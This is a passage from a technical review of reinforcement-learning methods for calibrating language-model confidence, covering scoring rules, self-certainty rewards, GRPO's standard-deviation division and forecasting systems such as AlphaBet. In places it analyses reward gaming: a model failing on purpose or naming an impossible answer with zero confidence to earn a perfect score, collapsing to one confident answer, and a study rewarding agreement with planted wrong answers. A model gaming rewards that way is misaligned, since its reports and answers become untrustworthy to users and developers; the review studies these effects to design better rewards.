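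On top of an ordinary reward for correctness, a correct solution earns an extra $0.1c$ and a wrong one loses $0.3c$. The confidence term therefore favours sharper predictions on problems that the model solves more than 75% of the time, and vaguer ones on problems that it solves less often. The term averages $+0.02c$ at a success rate of 80% and $-0.02c$ at 70%. However, the model cannot change $c$ as freely as it could change a written number, because making its arithmetic more random also produces more wrong answers, which the correctness reward discourages.

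Wang and Zhang compared their full method with ordinary supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, and the measured changes were in the expected direction. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of wrong solutions with $c$ above 0.5 was 15.34% under their method and 24.43% under the baseline, while the share of correct solutions above 0.5 was 32.11% and 20.12%, respectively. The differences were smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, at 10.37% against 12.33% for wrong solutions and 16.72% against 13.07% for correct ones.

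These figures show that confidence separates right from wrong solutions better, which a threshold reward also encourages. Wang and Zhang describe the confidence as well calibrated, but the figures don't show whether solutions with a $c$ of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. The comparison also changed two things at once, because their method begins with supervised training on solution outlines without numbers. In a separate test that isolated the confidence term, adding it raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the gain came from one benchmark of questions about tables.

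The two coefficients were chosen based on accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. Swapping them, which moves the switch from 0.75 to 0.25, lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 86.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 86.3% on Llama. The paper says that all four settings matched or exceeded the baselines, but its table shows one setting below the baseline for each model.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes penalising the absolute gap between confidence and correctness to preserve calibration, on the grounds that the penalty is zero when the two match exactly. That is true of a single answer whose outcome is known, but a model has to set its confidence beforehand. In the same paper, the untrained Qwen3-8B answered 55.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.097. If it could not tell easy questions from hard ones, its average penalty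 would be 0.494 for reporting an honest 55.6% confidence on every answer and 0.444 for claiming 100%. The penalty would therefore favour claiming 100%, which would raise the ECE to 0.444.

Sahoo did not test the proposal. The paper's experiment rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a smaller bonus for words such as "definitely" and "certainly". ECE rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which is well within chance. At the outset, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and training lasted only 750 steps. The bonus also applied to the model's wording, while ECE came from the probabilities of the option letters, so the wording could have changed without affecting ECE.

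### Training without an answer key

The second average, $\sum \pi \ln \pi$, appeals to researchers because it needs no correct answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, review the main versions:

- Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues, rewards self-certainty.
- RENT rewards low entropy at each token.
- Entropy minimisation uses either low token entropy or the average log-probability of the tokens that the model sampled.
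- RLSC rewards the plain probability of the sampled response.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) describes such measures as showing how close a distribution is to one with all its probability on a single outcome. In the three-option example, RLSC's average reward is $\sum \pi^2$, which is 0.46 for the honest model and 0.96 for a model with 98% of its probability on any one option.

Majority voting is a close relative. The program samples several responses to a question and rewards those that agree with the most common answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the effect for a question with two possible answers and three samples. If the model gives one answer with probability $\pi$, the average push on that answer's log-odds is

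$$F = \pi(1-\pi)(2\pi-1).$$

At $\pi = 0.6$ the push is +0.048, and at 0.4 it is −0.048, so whichever answer the model already prefers becomes more likely until the model is certain of it. Minimising entropy gives a push of $\pi(1-\pi)\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, which always has the same sign as the first.

This explains how accuracy can rise without any information about the answers. Suppose a model has 100 such questions, and it gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30. Its sampled answers are right 54% of the time. After complete sharpening, it always gives its preferred answer and is right on 70 questions. Taking its most common answer would have scored 70% before training too, so the model has become more consistent without learning any new answers. Before training, its preferred answers had a probability of 60% and were right 70% of the time,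 an ECE of 0.10. After training, they have a probability of 100% but are still right 70% of the time, so the ECE is 0.30.

If the preferred answer were instead right on only 30 questions, accuracy would fall from 46% to 30%, but the reward would still rise in exactly the same way.

### Early gains and later collapse

Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor matched GRPO, which used correct answers, on mathematical reasoning and sometimes did better on tasks outside its training, such as writing code. They argue that computing self-certainty with the current model during training guards against exploitation of the reward. But He, Zuo and colleagues found that accuracy rose at first and then fell with every method of this kind they trained. The timing of the collapse varied between methods and depended more on the initial model than on engineering choices.

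They attribute both phases to sharpening. Their theory shows that all these rewards amplify the model's initial preferences, which helps when confidence correlates with correctness but does serious harm otherwise. But they also found that training on small, specialised sets of questions avoided collapse even when all the initial preferences were wrong, and that reasoning could still improve when the majority votes were incorrect. Sharpening alone does not explain that improvement. Ding notes that even random rewards have helped some models, so part of the early gain may depend little on which answers earn the reward.

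Sharpening the answers to each question separately also does not explain the most extreme failure, in which the model gives the same answer to every question. Ding attributes this to parameters that questions share. Anything that shifts all answers in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number, receives a push from every question, while the part of the model specific to one question receives only that question's share of the training, which shrinks as the number of questions $N$ grows.

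In Ding's simplified model, half the questions start out favouring one answer and half the other. The two processes race. If the questions become certain of their separate answers first, the population is stable. If a small shared bias grows large enough before then, it pulls every question to the same answer. Accuracy falls to the share of questions for which that answer happens to be right, while the majority-vote reward goes to 1. The shared bias wins when $N$ exceeds roughly

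$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\bigl[F^\star/F(a)\bigr]}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence, $F(a)$ is the push at the initial confidence, and $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of that push. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a model that starts with 60% confidence in its preferred answers can train on about 170 questions, and one that starts with 75% can train on about 4,400. Above 79%, a small shared bias shrinks from the start, and this kind of collapse does not occur for any number of questions.

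The formula fits a result that Ding cites from He, Zuo and colleagues: training was stable with 128 questions or fewer, but models consistently exploited the reward with 512 or more. When Ding trained a small neural network without labels, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the formula forecasts poorly for real networks, because the way questions influence one another changes during training. Predictions from the initial network ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed.

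The remedies so far have limits. Ding added a bonus for varied answers across each batch of questions. This stopped the drift towards a single answer, but in the network the instability moved to another shared pattern, and accuracy still fell. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between responses at different levels of certainty, and reports better performance than earlier methods of this kind. The reward still comes entirely from the model's own distributions, so a confident error that is typical of the model can still receive the higher reward.

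### When confidence tracks correctness

Supporters of these rewards can reply that confidence is informative in a capable model. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence. It scores a solution by the average probability of the tokens in its final answer, and uses this score to pick the one correct solution from a set of ten, where random choice would succeed 10% of the time.

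| Method of choosing | Correct choice |
|---|---|
| Asking Qwen2.5-7B to grade each solution | 13.3% |
| Asking Qwen2.5-7B whether the answer is correct | 16.6% |
| Final-answer confidence, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% |
| Final-answer confidence, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.2% |
| Final-answer confidence, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% |
| Best of the separately trained reward models | 37.3% |

Across eight models, the ability to choose the right solution correlated with accuracy in mathematics (0.83). Confidence is therefore a better guide in stronger models, and self-certainty rewards should do less damage there. But even the best model in the table preferred a wrong solution six times out of ten. The test is hard, with nine wrong solutions for each right one, and most of the solutions came from other models. The results therefore do not show how often confidence is a poor guide to a model's own answers.

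The theoretical argument by Du and colleagues is weaker. It starts from the hypothesis that a stronger model's solutions are more likely to be correct, then substitutes confidence for the probability of being correct, which assumes the link between confidence and correctness that needs proof.

They also trained a model using both confidence and an answer key. Their program sampled solutions, sorted them into correct and incorrect with the key, and paired those with the largest differences in confidence. It then trained the model to prefer the correct solution in every pair, so confidence affected only which pairs were used. After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 38.7% of the time instead of 27.1%.

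The effect of a self-certainty reward depends on how often the model's preferred answer is right. A model that prefers the right answer to 95% of its training questions will mostly become more consistent, which may be enough for someone who wants one good answer per question. But it also becomes certain of its wrong answers to the other 5%, so this defence of the reward applies to accuracy and not to calibration.

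### The CORE pilot

The third average, $\sum \pi \ln q$, has an advantage over self-certainty because its target can contain real information about the answers. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) tried it while developing a method called CORE. The paper studies vision decision models, which answer multiple-choice questions about images by giving a probability for each option, without generating text. These models often give a merged option such as "upper left or bottom right" less probability than "upper left" alone, although the merged option cannot be less likely.

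CORE trains a model on regrouped versions of each question. The target gives 70% weight to the original model's answer and 30% to a slightly softened version of the correct label. When options are merged, their targets are added together. In the pilot, the model sampled options, and the reward for each was the log of its target probability.

This reward favours the option with the largest target, so grouping the answers differently can change the best strategy. Suppose the targets for A, B and C are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The best strategy is to give A a probability of 1. If the question instead offers "A" and "B or C", the targets are 0.40 and 0.60, and the best strategy is to give "B or C" a probability of 1. The model would then contradict itself, giving A a probability of 1 on the first question and 0 on the second.

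Noh and colleagues ran the pilot on a model with 0.85 billion parameters, in four versions that chose the training questions differently. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.056 to between 0.260 and 0.273. Before training, the model gave merged options that did not contain the correct answer 0.66 times the summed probability of their members. After 200 steps it gave them 3.7 to 4.5 times that sum, and after 600 steps of one version, 5.2 times. The researchers ran each version only once, but they attribute the effect to the reward because it was large and appeared in all four.

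### The log-ratio reward

The final version of CORE subtracts the log of the model's own probability:

$$r = \ln q(a) - \ln \pi(a), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r] = \sum \pi \ln q - \sum \pi \ln \pi = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q).$$

This is the third average minus the second. The incentive to favour the most likely option and the penalty for certainty balance exactly at the target, where the divergence is zero. In the first example, the honest model now gets a reward of 0, the one with 98% on A gets −0.424, and the one with 98% on C gets −2.162.

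If the model gives A 80%, B 15% and C 5%, sampling A gives a reward of $\ln(0.6/0.8) = -0.288$, while sampling B or C gives +0.693. Because the reward is negative for A and positive for B and C, training corrects the model by moving probability from A to B and C.

With this reward, the same small model reached an ECE of 1.7 points, and its accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.1%. Supervised training on the labels alone produced similar accuracy, 66.6%, but an ECE of 21.3. Calibration worsened in the largest model, with 26 billion parameters, where ECE rose from 1.7 to 3.2. Noh and colleagues got nearly identical results when they trained towards the same target by computing the divergence exactly instead of sampling, so reinforcement learning is unnecessary for questions with a handful of options. It helps when there are too many possible answers to sum over, because it needs only the probabilities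 of the sampled answers.

The log-ratio reward trains a model to match its target, so the target's probabilities must be calibrated. When Noh and colleagues gave the label all the weight in the target, ECE rose to 13.3. Part of the reason may be that the log-ratio reward is not proper when the target is a single outcome. Averaged over many similar questions with different labels, it favours probabilities proportional to the geometric mean of the targets. For example, suppose there are three options with true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the labels are softened by 5%, the average reward is highest when the model gives about 70%, 21% and 9%. If they are softened by only 0.1%, it is highest at about 90%, 8% and 2%. The ordinary log score avoids this problem because it averages the labels without taking their logarithms.

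### Subtracting the model's own probability

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, use a correction that works with plain right-or-wrong outcomes. Their model also chooses among declared options without generating text. For each sampled option $a$, the reward is correctness minus the probability that the model gave it:

$$r(a) = d(a) - \pi(a),$$

where $d(a)$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A correct answer given 90% probability earns 0.1, and a wrong one loses 0.9. A correct answer given 25% earns 0.75, so at first sight the reward seems to favour doubt.

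In the example where the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, sampling A earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, sampling B earns +0.15 and sampling C earns +0.05. Training therefore lowers probabilities that are too high and raises those that are too low. When the model's probabilities equal the true ones, every option earns zero on average and the updates cancel out. With an accuracy reward alone, the three options would earn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on average whatever the model's probabilities, so training would keep pushing towards A.

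The update is in fact that of a proper scoring rule. The training program treats the reward as a fixed number, so the expected update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bigl[d(a)-\pi(a)\bigr]\,\nabla \ln \pi(a) = \sum_a \bigl[d(a)-\pi(a)\bigr]\,\nabla \pi(a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_a \bigl[\pi(a)-d(a)\bigr]^2.$$

The right-hand side reduces half the Brier score, where the score is summed over all the options. Subtracting the average reward of a group of $G$ samples scales the update by $(G-1)/G$, because each sample contributes to its own baseline. Gan and colleagues use 32 samples, so this factor is 0.97.

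The training program must treat the reward as a constant when it computes the gradient. The average reward, $\sum \pi(q-\pi)$, is highest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the true probabilities and equal ones, at about 47%, 32% and 22% in the example. Differentiating through the subtracted probability as well would therefore train the model to be underconfident. Developers should not expect the average reward to keep rising, since it is exactly zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

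Gan and colleagues compared this reward with supervised training on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using about 10,000 test questions. Both versions were trained for 1,000 steps and shared the first 200, which were supervised.

| Measure | Supervised (log and Brier scores) | Correctness minus probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.795 | 0.793 |
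| Confident answers to unanswerable questions | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, and ECE was lower in all three runs with the reward. The model was slightly worse at identifying questions that lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The experiment shows that a model can learn usable probabilities from the outcomes of its own choices, at least after initial supervised training.

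Both corrections depend on the model's probabilities still reflecting doubt when it chooses an option. They do when a model answers directly, but Yaldiz and colleagues found that a model that reasons first usually gives its final label a probability close to 1. Nearly all the samples in a group are then the same option, so the model learns nothing from them.

Gan and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two options, this division would make the advantages depend only on which option earned more and how often the model sampled each. It would remove the information that the subtraction had added about how far the model's probability was from the outcome.

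## How the training algorithm changes what the reward teaches

A proper scoring rule gives the honest probability the highest average reward. However, GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and trains on that. The subtraction is harmless, but the division can make training favour certainty over the honest probability. This is easiest to see in forecasting.

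### One outcome for every forecast

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. It either rains or it doesn't, so one outcome is little evidence of whether 70% was a good forecast. But outcomes are easy to collect. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives a model only information from before an event and scores its forecast with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known.

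When a model forecasts an event several times, the program scores every response in the group against the same outcome, whereas a group of answers to a question may include both right and wrong ones.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested four algorithms on such data: standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, PPO, and leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the others. The reward was the log score, which was $\ln c$ if the event happened and $\ln(1-c)$ if it did not, where $c$ is the stated probability of the event.

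For the first task, the researchers created 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of "yes", which they used to draw one answer per question. Their "model" was only a set of adjustable numbers used to choose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category.

In the second task, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real experiments. The prompt named a gene and 15 marker genes that described a pattern of activity in cells. The model gave the probability, from 1% to 99%, that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern. The effect was strong in half the examples, and none of the test genes appeared in training.

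| Algorithm | Artificial: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Genes: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Here ECE compares the forecast probability of the event with how often it happened, and accuracy counts a forecast as correct if it is on the right side of 0.5. On the artificial task, the model trained with standard GRPO learned to forecast 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. Categories above 0.5 have a true probability of about 0.75 on average, so a forecast of 0.99 is too high by about 0.24, which matches the measured ECE. Accuracy did not fall because the forecasts were on the right side of 0.5.

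Bereket and Leskovec also tested whether the problem came from the limit that PPO and GRPO both place on the size of each update. On the artificial task, even a very tight limit made almost no difference.

The gene result for GRPO reflects the model at a late stage of training, not the best model GRPO produced. GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early, but the researchers deliberately evaluated it at the same late step as the other methods. A developer monitoring the log score could have stopped training sooner, but accuracy alone would have given them no reason to.

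### How the division favours certainty

Consider an event with a true probability of 70%. Half the responses in a group say 70% and the other half say 90%.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | 70% | 30% | |
| Log score for saying 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Log score for saying 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| Advantage of 90%, mean subtracted | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
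| Advantage of 90%, also divided | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Saying 90% usually brings a small gain and occasionally a large loss. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the log score makes the loss large enough to outweigh the gains, so the average advantage is negative and training correctly moves away from 90%. But the standard deviation is also larger when the event does not happen (0.549 compared with 0.126), so dividing by it makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the gain is more frequent, training with the division favours 90%.

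In this group, the division has turned the log score into something like the linear score, which favours the more extreme forecast whenever the event is more likely than not. For larger groups with a mix of reports, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate average advantage for stating $c$:

$$p\,\frac{\ln c - \mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{\ln(1-c) - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

Here $p$ is the true probability, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same quantities when it does not. Without the two standard deviations, the best report would be $p$. With them, the update behaves as if the odds of the event were

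$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

The second factor depends on how sure the model is. If its reports cluster closely around $m$, the spread of $\ln c$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$ and the spread of $\ln(1-c)$ to $1/(1-m)$. The ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is then about $m/(1-m)$, which is 2.3 at 70%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The surer the model becomes, the more the division shrinks the penalty for being wrong relative to the reward for being right.

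When the reports start at an honest 70%, the update's target is about 84%. Once they reach 84%, the target becomes 93%, and then 97%. The target is always more extreme than the current reports, so the process ends only at the top of the scale. For an event with a probability below 50%, the same process ends at the bottom. This is what happened in the artificial task.

Replacing the log score with the Brier score would not help. The slopes of the Brier reward at $m$ are $2(1-m)$ if the event happens and $-2m$ if it does not, so the ratio of the spreads is again $m/(1-m)$. The first condition in Tan and colleagues' theorem requires this ratio of slopes for any smooth rule under which honesty is best. In simulations, Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias with the Brier score and suspected that it applied to strictly proper rules in general.

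Question answering has the same problem when every response in a group gives the same answer, because the responses then share an outcome. If a model always gives one answer to each question and is right on 70% of the questions, the division pushes its stated confidence towards 100%. An accuracy reward does not prevent this, because it adds the same amount to every response in the group and the subtraction removes it.

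The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, so that the average update goes in the direction the scoring rule was designed to produce. Damani and colleagues did this when they trained RLCR, following *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They thought it might help the model learn from examples where its confidence was extremely wrong.

### Events with several possible outcomes

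With more than two outcomes, the division does not always make a model overconfident. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, show that in a very large group the update aims for a distorted set of probabilities:

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence the model has found, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the responses' rewards when $k$ happens. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if every outcome has the same standard deviation. Otherwise, it gives too little weight to outcomes for which the rewards vary a lot.

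Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and half the responses give exactly those probabilities. The distortion depends on the probabilities in the other half. These targets apply to the log score.

| Other half of the responses | Resulting target |
|---|---|
| 90%, 7.5%, 2.5% | 84%, 12%, 4% |
| 30%, 52.5%, 17.5% | 55%, 34%, 11% |

In the first row, the responses differ most, in relative terms, on the two unlikely outcomes, so those outcomes lose weight and the target is too sharp. In the second row, they differ most on the most likely outcome, so the target is too flat. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is never flatter than the true distribution if less likely outcomes always have larger standard deviations. Otherwise, the division can flatten the probabilities or move weight from one outcome to another.

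The result applies to a single update with fixed evidence. In their system, AlphaBet, the responses in a group may be based on different news articles, so the formula does not predict exactly where training will end. They therefore tested the division directly, with both the Brier score and the log score as rewards. Under either reward, the Brier and log scores of models trained with the division worsened as training continued, while the share of events on which the models ranked the true outcome first did not differ significantly. The division mostly damaged calibration rather than the models' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the forecasts in these runs became too sharp.

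AlphaBet leaves out the division and uses the Brier score. It trains GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. For each event, the model searches a news archive on several dates before the result, using only articles available by each date, and gives a probability for every listed outcome. The table shows results on later events. The Brier score here sums over all outcomes, so it can reach 2.

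| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Brier score | FutureX: accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

The trained model's gain came more from using evidence better than from searching better. When Ye and colleagues gave both models the same articles, the trained one's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. When they kept the model reading the articles the same and replaced the articles the untrained model had found with those the trained model had found, the score improved by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model still forecast less well than the market on Forecast-Dojo, where its average log score was 0.40 lower.

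The log-score version had a second, much smaller flaw. To avoid infinite penalties, the program raised any probability below 0.001 for the true outcome to 0.001, but it had no matching upper limit. With two outcomes, claiming 100% therefore earns more on average than reporting the true probability once that probability is above about 99.7%. *Rewarding Doubt* limited both ends, so a claim of 100% earned no more than one of 99.9%.

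### Why the size of a penalty disappears

The division also affects rewards for abstaining, where a developer sets a confidence threshold through the penalty for a wrong answer. He and colleagues show why such penalties can have so little effect. Take a group in which a share $\rho$ of the responses earns the reward $r_H$ and the rest earn a lower reward $r_L$. The mean and standard deviation are

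$$\rho r_H + (1-\rho) r_L \qquad\text{and}\qquad (r_H - r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

Subtracting the mean from each reward leaves $(1-\rho)(r_H-r_L)$ for the better responses and $-\rho(r_H-r_L)$ for the worse ones. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference $r_H - r_L$:

$$A_H = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_L = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

Only the shares remain. The next table applies this to 16 responses, of which 12 abstain and 4 give a wrong answer.

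| Threshold | Reward for a wrong answer | Its advantage without division | Its advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.053 | −0.039 | −1.73 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −6.75 | −1.73 |

Raising the penalty from 0.053 to 9 changes nothing in this group. After the division, the penalty's size affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With 4 correct answers, 4 wrong ones and 8 abstentions, for example, an abstention has an advantage of 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and +0.49 at 0.9. He et al. found that groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training. Most groups eventually had only one reward value and so produced no update, and most of the others had two.

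This explains why one model failed to learn many thresholds in earlier work. Wu, Liu and colleagues had attributed the failure to noise from training on many thresholds at once, and Mohamadi and colleagues had suggested that a single model lacks the capacity. But the RLEC models from He and colleagues, which trained without the division, learned to respond to the threshold, so neither obstacle was enough to prevent learning at the sizes they tested.

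The calculation may also explain the behaviour of the five TruthRL models described in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. At a threshold of 0, a wrong answer and an abstention get the same reward, so a group containing only those two produces no update. At 0.05, the abstention gets a slightly higher reward, and the division scales this small difference up to the same size as a large one. That would explain why the models answer much less often at 0.05 than at 0, and why they behave similarly at all the higher thresholds.

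Removing the division has a cost, because large penalties can then dominate the updates, which is why RLEC needed its changing reward scale.

### Accuracy rewards for forecasters

A forecaster may need an accuracy reward as well as the Brier score, depending on who chooses the possible answers. If the question lists them, as in AlphaBet, the Brier score alone is enough. The model cannot improve its score by failing on purpose, because it has no influence on the event and its score gets worse if it gives the true outcome a low probability.

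A developer could still add a bonus whenever the outcome with the highest stated probability occurs. Honest probabilities would remain the best report, because they always rank the most likely outcome first. The bonus would strengthen the incentive to get the ranking right, but not the incentive to state accurate probabilities. It also could not fix the problem caused by the division. In the earlier example, the responses that gave 70% and 90% would receive the same bonus, so subtracting the mean would remove it.

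An open question such as "Who will win the election?" requires the model to name a candidate as well as state its confidence. If the Brier score were the only reward, the model could name someone who is not running, state zero confidence and receive a perfect score. Training therefore needs an accuracy reward with at least as much weight as the Brier score, as in ordinary question answering.

OpenForecaster, a 2025 method by Chandak and colleagues, trains on open questions of this kind, generated from news articles. Ye and colleagues used it to train GLM-4.5-Air for comparison. The model's Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, although accuracy there rose from 41.6% to 42.8%. These results do not show that AlphaBet's reward is better, because the training questions also differed and OpenForecaster learned from passages supplied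 in advance. In the tests, the trained model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained forecasters on yes-or-no questions with ReMax rather than GRPO, using data that included 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. Its best forecaster combined seven training runs and reached a Brier score of 0.190 on the ordinary scale, where always saying 50% scores 0.25. It earned a 10% return in simulated bets on Polymarket.

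### Which tokens receive the signal

Even without the division, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Under a composite reward such as RLCR's, the quality of the stated confidence therefore also affects the updates to the reasoning and answer tokens.

Under accuracy minus the Brier score, two correct responses to the same question with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.2 earn 0.99 and 0.36. The second has a negative advantage, so the update makes all of it less likely, including its correct reasoning. If both answers are wrong and the confidences are 0.1 and 0.9, they earn −0.01 and −0.81, and the update reinforces the first response's mistaken reasoning along with its suitably low confidence. Much of this averages out over many samples because good reasoning earns more on the whole, but it adds noise.

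A developer can avoid this by training only the model's confidence, as *Rewarding Doubt* does. But when Damani and colleagues used this method on a model already trained on accuracy, its AUROC stayed close to chance.

A third option is to train both parts at once with separate signals. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DCPO. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. DCPO computes two advantages for each response, one from an accuracy reward and one from a confidence reward. It applies the accuracy advantage only to the tokens before the marker and the confidence advantage only to the tokens after it.

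This removes the direct incentive to fail on purpose, whatever the scoring rule. A wrong answer with zero confidence may earn a perfect confidence reward, but the answer's tokens do not receive that reward. The relative weight of accuracy and calibration therefore matters much less. The separation is incomplete, however, because both rewards update the same model parameters.

Ma and colleagues justify the separation with a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. They assume the model is more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones. Making correct responses more frequent then raises average confidence, which has to fall to correct the overconfidence. But they treat accuracy as fixed when they work out how to improve calibration. If a model has 0.9 confidence in its correct responses and 0.7 in its wrong ones, and half are correct, its average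 confidence is 0.80, which exceeds its accuracy by 0.30. If 60% become correct, average confidence rises to 0.82, but it now exceeds accuracy by only 0.22. Higher accuracy has improved calibration, so the proof does not establish a general conflict.

The experiments are better evidence. Ma and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems and tested them on five test sets. The table gives average accuracy and, for the two methods that train confidence, expected calibration error (ECE).

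| Model | Accuracy reward | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | 59.8%, 0.140 | 64.5%, 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | 10.6%, 0.334 | 14.1%, 0.315 |

DCPO recovered the accuracy that RLCR lost, while its ECE was only slightly lower. Results on programming tasks were similar. On one of the three sets, accuracy was 32.0% with an accuracy reward, 26.7% with RLCR and 31.4% with DCPO. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also separated right answers from wrong ones better under DCPO. Its AUROC was 0.86 on MATH-500, compared with 0.78 under RLCR, and 0.95 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.62, though AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

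The two methods also differ in their targets for stated confidence. DCPO uses the kind of target that Wang and colleagues used for supervised training, halfway between the response's own correctness and the success rate of its group. If 3 of 8 responses are correct, the target is 0.69 for each correct one and 0.19 for each wrong one. When the researchers kept the signals separate but used only the response's own correctness as the target, accuracy was 58.7% and ECE was 0.138. When they used only the group's success rate, accuracy was 60.5%, but ECE rose to 0.209. Removing the separation gave an accuracy of 57.3% and an ECE of 0.258, so the separation appears to matter for both accuracy and calibration.

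The confidence reward is not proper. It is minus the absolute gap between confidence and target, so a model that cannot tell which of its responses are correct earns the most reward on average by stating the more common target. That means stating 0.19 instead of 0.375 when 3 of 8 responses are correct, and 0.81 instead of 0.625 when 5 of 8 are. Including the group's success rate in the target limits this error to 25 percentage points, whereas a target based on correctness alone would favour reports of 0 or 1. Ma and colleagues' theorem about honest confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it does not cover the reward they used. Squaring the gap would fix this without changing the rest of the method.

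Damani and colleagues' confidence-only training may have worked less well because it began after accuracy training had finished, while DCPO trains both parts from the start.

### Noisy outcomes and incoherent reasoning

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) train a model to forecast which team will win an American football game from the situation at a given play. Training with the Brier score on each game's actual result made calibration worse. They say this happened because a single result is a very noisy target and because rewarding the final number made the model's reasoning incoherent. Their method therefore combines a less noisy target with protection for the reasoning.

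They reduced the noise by replacing the result with a win rate estimated from past games in similar situations. If a team wins 70% of the time in some situation, a single result has a standard deviation of 0.46 around that rate, while the average of 100 independent games has a standard deviation of 0.046.

An averaged target also protects against the bias that GRPO introduces when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The bias arises because the same forecast is scored against different outcomes, and the rewards have a different standard deviation for each outcome. If the target is always 0.7, the forecast closest to 0.7 always gets the highest reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cannot change how the forecasts rank.

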